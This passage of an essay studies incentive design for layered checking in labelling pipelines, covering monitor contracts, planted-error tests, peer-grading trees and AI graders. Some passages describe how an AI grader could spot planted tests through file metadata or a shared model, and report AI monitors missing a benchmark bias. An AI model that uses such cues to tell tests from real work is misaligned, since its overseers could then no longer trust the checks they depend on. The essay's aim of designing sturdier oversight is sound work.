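| Watches and reports truthfully | 0.95 × $1.05 + 0.05 × $20 = $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Rests and always reports work | 0.95 × $1.05 = $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | 0.05 × $20 = $1 | $0 | $1 |

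The monitor gains nothing by resting, whichever report they make. At these rates, watching and resting are equally good for the monitor, but raising both payments by 10% would make watching better, with a gain of $1.20 compared with $1.10 for resting. If the principal asks the monitor to watch 10% of the time, the worker earns $10 on those occasions, or $1 on average, which covers the effort of working.

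The regress stops because the principal already knows the right report. Rahman also proves that the principal can ignore any shirking by the monitor that no test could detect. Whatever the worker did, such a monitor's reports would follow the same pattern as a diligent monitor's, so they would still expose a lazy worker. A reviewer's faster method is therefore harmless if it works just as well on every possible label, but the owner should worry about a shortcut that works only on the kinds of test currently in use.

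### Rare tests and shared secrets

The monitor's payment for reporting shirking must rise as tests become rarer. If the principal asks the worker to shirk 1% of the time, the monitor must earn $100 for reporting it, and at 0.1% the payment is $1,000. If the principal can't pay more than $5 for a report, at least one request in five must be to shirk, which wastes at least a fifth of the worker's time. Rahman treats unlimited payments as a benchmark, not a realistic budget.

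In a feedback pipeline, the labeller is the worker and the reviewer is the monitor. The owner can test the reviewer by reversing some correct labels before review, so labellers don't have to make deliberate mistakes. If checking a label takes effort worth $0.20 and the owner reverses 5% of labels, the owner pays the reviewer $0.21 for passing a good label and $4 for flagging a reversed one. Reviewers who miss 20% of bad labels and wrongly flag 5% of good ones need a third more, $0.28 and $5.33, to make checking worthwhile.

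Labellers also make mistakes that the owner did not request. Under the basic contract, a reviewer who correctly flagged one would lose the fee, because the owner would think the label was right. The owner should therefore apply the payments only to items with known answers, mixed unmarked into the rest. If a tenth of the reviewer's items have known answers, and half of those carry reversed labels, the owner has to pay $4 for each correct verdict on a known item. This figure comes from the earlier deterrence condition, with an audit rate of 10% and an accuracy gap of 50 percentage points.

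The contract also fails if the worker tells the monitor what the principal asked for. The monitor can then earn the full $2 without watching, and the worker can stop working. Rahman adjusts the payments so that the worker has no reason to share the secret truthfully for free, but the monitor can still buy it. Ortner and Chassang (2017) found in *Making Corruption Harder* that a principal can sometimes hinder such deals by randomizing the monitor's incentives and telling only the monitor what they are. The worker then doesn't know how large a bribe the monitor would accept.

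Reversing labels after the labeller has finished keeps the test secret from the labeller, unless the labeller and reviewer can compare notes. A labeller who sees a reversed label can say "I didn't choose that", and the reviewer will know it is a test. Some of the contractors in the 404 Media story discussed doubtful examples with their reviewers in chat channels, which would make such an exchange easy.

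An AI grader doesn't need to be paid $20 for a rare catch, so the payment problem disappears. Secrecy still matters, because a grader with access to the project's files might find the original label or an edit date that reveals the test. If the grader and the software that plants the errors use the same model, the grader may also recognise those errors unusually easily.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a test with known answers to check whether two AI monitors used their evidence at all. The monitors had to pick the one account of a conversation that their evidence supported. The researchers added the made-up word "zorblax" to the correct account and a matching line to the evidence. The monitors scored 0.976 and 0.990, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so ignoring the evidence could not explain low scores elsewhere. However, a nonsense word is much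 easier to match than a subtle error.

### A tree with one expert at the top

Testing every reviewer directly takes more of the owner's time as the workforce grows. In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015) looked for a way to keep the trusted person's workload fixed when students grade one another's homework. In one class of 83, the share of students who gave full marks to everything they graded had reached 60% by the 13th assignment. Careful graders got low marks for their grading because they disagreed with the others.

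In one scheme, the graders form a tree with the instructor at the top. Each grader shares one item with the person directly above, without knowing which item it is, and loses marks if their grades for it differ. Everyone has the same job of grading homework, and the people higher up grade some items that others have also graded.

Suppose everyone grades 20 items, and checkers regrade one item from each person they check. An expert who grades only 20 items can then check 20 people, who check 400, who check 8,000. Those 8,000 people grade 160,000 items, and the 420 people between them and the expert do 8,400 regrades, which adds about 5% to the work.

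The proof works downwards from the expert. People in the top layer know that the expert will grade one of their items accurately, so their best choice is to grade them all accurately. People in the next layer can work this out, so they expect an accurate comparison too and make the same choice. The argument repeats at every layer. Grading honestly pays if

P > K(H − D),

where P is the penalty for being caught, K is the number of items per grader, and H and D are the costs of grading an item honestly and of shirking on it. If honest grading costs $0.20 an item and shirking costs nothing, the penalty for 20 items has to exceed $4.

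This formula assumes that the comparison always exposes shirking and never penalises careful work. If careful graders are right 90% of the time on two-way comparisons, a grader who tosses a coin agrees with a careful superior 50% of the time, while a careful grader agrees 82% of the time. The penalty for each mismatch then has to be at least $12.50, compared with $10 when the superior is an expert who is always right. This minimum stays the same however deep the tree gets, because careful graders in every layer are equally accurate. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues proved in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) that the incentive doesn't weaken with depth in a more general model. It also holds despite occasional mistakes by the supervisor and differences in ability, provided enough graders are proficient.

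The tree can also prevent everyone from picking the longer answer, which peer prediction can't guarantee. A checker who always picked the longer answer would match a careful superior only 58% of the time, so a penalty of about $17 per mismatch would make careful reading worthwhile. The top layer would read carefully, and the layers below would do the same.

The scheme depends on several assumptions:

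- Items have right answers, or at least a quality that careful graders can measure.
- Graders act in their own interest, expect others to do the same, and care enough about the penalty.
- Nobody can tell which item they share with the person above.
- Graders know which layer they are in.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the last assumption matters a great deal. In the example, a grader who didn't know their layer would have only a 20 in 8,420 chance of being compared with the expert. The chain of reasoning then couldn't start at the top, and if the other graders were guessing, guessing could become the best response.

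The tree is also fragile in practice. If one person in the top layer shirks despite the penalty, the 420 people below them lose their link to the expert, and the 20 directly below may lose pay even if they do good work. de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos acknowledge that a grader's reward depends on supervisors at every level.

Their classroom evidence comes from a simpler scheme in which instructors regraded some of the homework directly. Before instructors could do this, 24.3% of students gave full marks to everything they graded. On 31 assignments where instructors used the option, 11.3% did. The researchers conclude that unjustified full marks effectively ceased, but when instructors checked top grades, their own grades were within 10% of full marks only 73% of the time. The comparison was not randomised, and it did not test how people behave several layers below the instructor.

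The proof does not apply to deployed AI graders, because they don't work harder when they expect an accurate comparison. A tree of AI graders could still show how much the layers disagree, but something other than this incentive would have to make each layer accurate.

### Rechecking 5% at every layer

Many owners would use a simpler design, in which each layer rechecks a fixed share of the work from the layer below. In the example pipeline, reviewers recheck 5% of the 100,000 labels, the expert panel rechecks 5% of the reviewers' work, and a senior expert could recheck 5% of the panel's. The table shows how high the fault rate could still be, with 95% confidence, if a layer found no faults.

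| Who rechecks | Items | Highest fault rate consistent with finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Expert panel | 250 | 1.2% |
| Senior expert | about 12 | 22% |

By the third layer, a clean result is very weak evidence that the panel below checked carefully. Only 8% of labels are bad, so a panel that approved everything without looking would be wrong on 8% of items, and twelve random rechecks of its work would find no errors 37% of the time.

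The owner could instead plant 12 errors in the panel's batch by reversing 12 labels known to be right. Twelve random items contain only about one bad label, so testing the panel on 12 naturally occurring errors would take about 150 random rechecks.

The next table compares the two methods. It assumes that the senior expert is always right, that the panel raises no false alarms, and that the panel passes the test if it catches at least nine of the 12 planted errors.

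| The panel | No faults found in 12 random rechecks | Passes the test with 12 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, misses 10% of bad labels | 91% | 97% |
| Checks half the items and approves the rest | 58% | 4% |
| Approves everything | 37% | 0% |

For about the same effort, the planted errors give a far clearer answer, provided they are plausible and come with clean copies. The result applies only to the kinds of error the owner thought to plant. Even if the panel catches all 12, its true miss rate on errors like these could be as high as 22%, because the sample is so small.

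### What does another layer buy?

A layer can remove bad labels itself, and it can reveal that the layer below isn't working. In the example pipeline, revealing failures is worth far more. The comparison below uses invented prices and these assumptions:

- An AI grade costs $0.01, a reviewer's judgement $1 and an expert's judgement $10.
- The AI grader misses 30% of bad labels and the reviewers miss 20%. Both wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.
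- The owner removes every flagged label, and everything from labellers with far more flags than the rest.
- A checker that shirks flags a random tenth of labels, so the number of flags looks normal.
- An owner who discovers that a layer has failed replaces it and repeats the check, at a further cost that the table leaves out.

A working AI grader flags about 375 of each coin-tosser's 1,000 labels, compared with about 72 of each careful labeller's, so the owner can identify the ten coin-tossers and remove all their labels. About 900 bad labels from the careful labellers remain.

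| Checks | Cost | Bad labels left if every checker works | If the AI grader shirks | If the AI grader and any reviewers shirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader | $1,000 | 900 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| AI grader and reviewers | $6,000 | 860 | 860 | 7,200 |
| AI grader, reviewers and panel | $8,500 | 860 | 860 | 860 |
| AI grader with 20 planted errors | $1,200 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

When everyone does their job, the reviewers remove only about 40 more bad labels, at well over $100 per label, and the panel removes about one. Both are valuable mainly as insurance, because they reveal failures that would otherwise leave more than 7,000 bad labels in the dataset.

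Planting 20 errors provides most of that insurance for $200, which pays experts to confirm the original labels. A working grader should catch about 14 of them, while one that flags at random should catch about two. But if the grader catches 70% of planted errors and only 40% of real ones, it would do well on this test and still leave about 1,800 bad labels instead of the expected 900.

The panel's 250 random checks could reveal this problem if the experts judged finished labels directly. The experts should find about 20 bad labels, of which the grader would have missed about 12 instead of the expected six. This pipeline probably needs only one full check by an AI grader, planted errors to test the grader, and a random sample for the expert panel. Together these would cost $3,700, less than half as much as all three layers. Reviewers would be worth adding if someone had to resolve the flagged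 labels, or if the work needed skills that the AI grader lacked.

In general, a further layer is worth having if

chance that the layers below have failed × chance that the new layer notices × harm it would prevent

is greater than the cost of the layer and the expected cost of repairs. If there is a 5% chance that both the AI grader and the reviewers are shirking, the panel prevents about 315 bad labels on average, at roughly $8 each before repairs. If the chance is 0.1%, the cost rises to about $400 each. Each new layer usually insures against a less likely combination of failures, and with 5% rechecks it is also less likely to notice them.

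This calculation can go wrong if the layers fail together. If reviewers paste their work into the same model that does the AI grading, both may miss the same errors, and adding more layers like them won't catch those errors. The calculation also simplifies by assuming a constant miss rate. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes AI judges as correctors whose catch rate varies across parts of a task, so an acceptable average can hide a type of label that hardly anyone is checking.

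Adding another layer can also do harm. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check other models' work on 19 compliance tasks, and varied how much detail the checkers were given about the steps taken. The checkers caught nearly all the errors, because the evidence was always visible. But more detail led some of them to reject more correct work. An owner who adds a layer to read the reports of the layer below should therefore measure its false alarms as well as the errors it catches.

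### What must the last checker be?

Every chain of checks must end in a trusted root, a source of answers that the owner accepts without another layer above it. A person of imperfect character can be the root if they already know the answer. Ann can judge Bob's report because she knows whether she took the money, and an owner who reverses a correct label likewise knows that the label is now wrong.

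The last check must be based on the correct answer, and an AI judge's confidence doesn't establish that it is. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a study of AI safety monitors, reports that two leading AI models approved all 40 parts of an early version of the study's benchmark. A simple statistical test then showed that the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a bias that both models had missed. Fixing the bias overturned three of the paper's main findings.

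Software is a better last checker for questions it can settle, since anyone can rerun the check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, recommends letting fixed software checks make the final decision and using the AI judge as an adviser. The judge considers questions that software can't settle, such as whether a change teaches the agent to reason or just to memorise a training case, but it can't approve anything the software has rejected.

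For most preference labels, the last checker has to be a small group of people. They should judge blind and without using the AI models they are checking. They don't have to be infallible, but mistakes unrelated to the labellers' own shrink the measured difference between careful and careless work. The measured difference is 80% of its true size if the group is right 90% of the time, and 20% if it is right 60% of the time.

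The last checker also shouldn't profit from a particular verdict. Rahman objects to an older proposal by the economists Alchian and Demsetz to motivate the monitor by letting them keep the firm's profits. A monitor who pays wages out of those profits has a reason to report that people shirked. An owner who keeps the money from failed checks has the same incentive.

In Rahman's version with two workers, nobody needs to monitor the principal. If the monitor's report doesn't match what the principal asked for, the monitor pays a penalty to the workers. All the payments add up to zero, so the principal gains nothing by lying about the requests. A pipeline owner could do something similar by putting all deductions into a bonus pool for the other labellers.

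Hurwicz's example of a top-level guardian is the voters, who suffer if officials are corrupt and can remove them. A dataset buyer is in a similar position. A buyer who draws a random sample and pays independent experts to judge it doesn't have to trust anyone in the pipeline, and can refuse the next batch if the results are bad.
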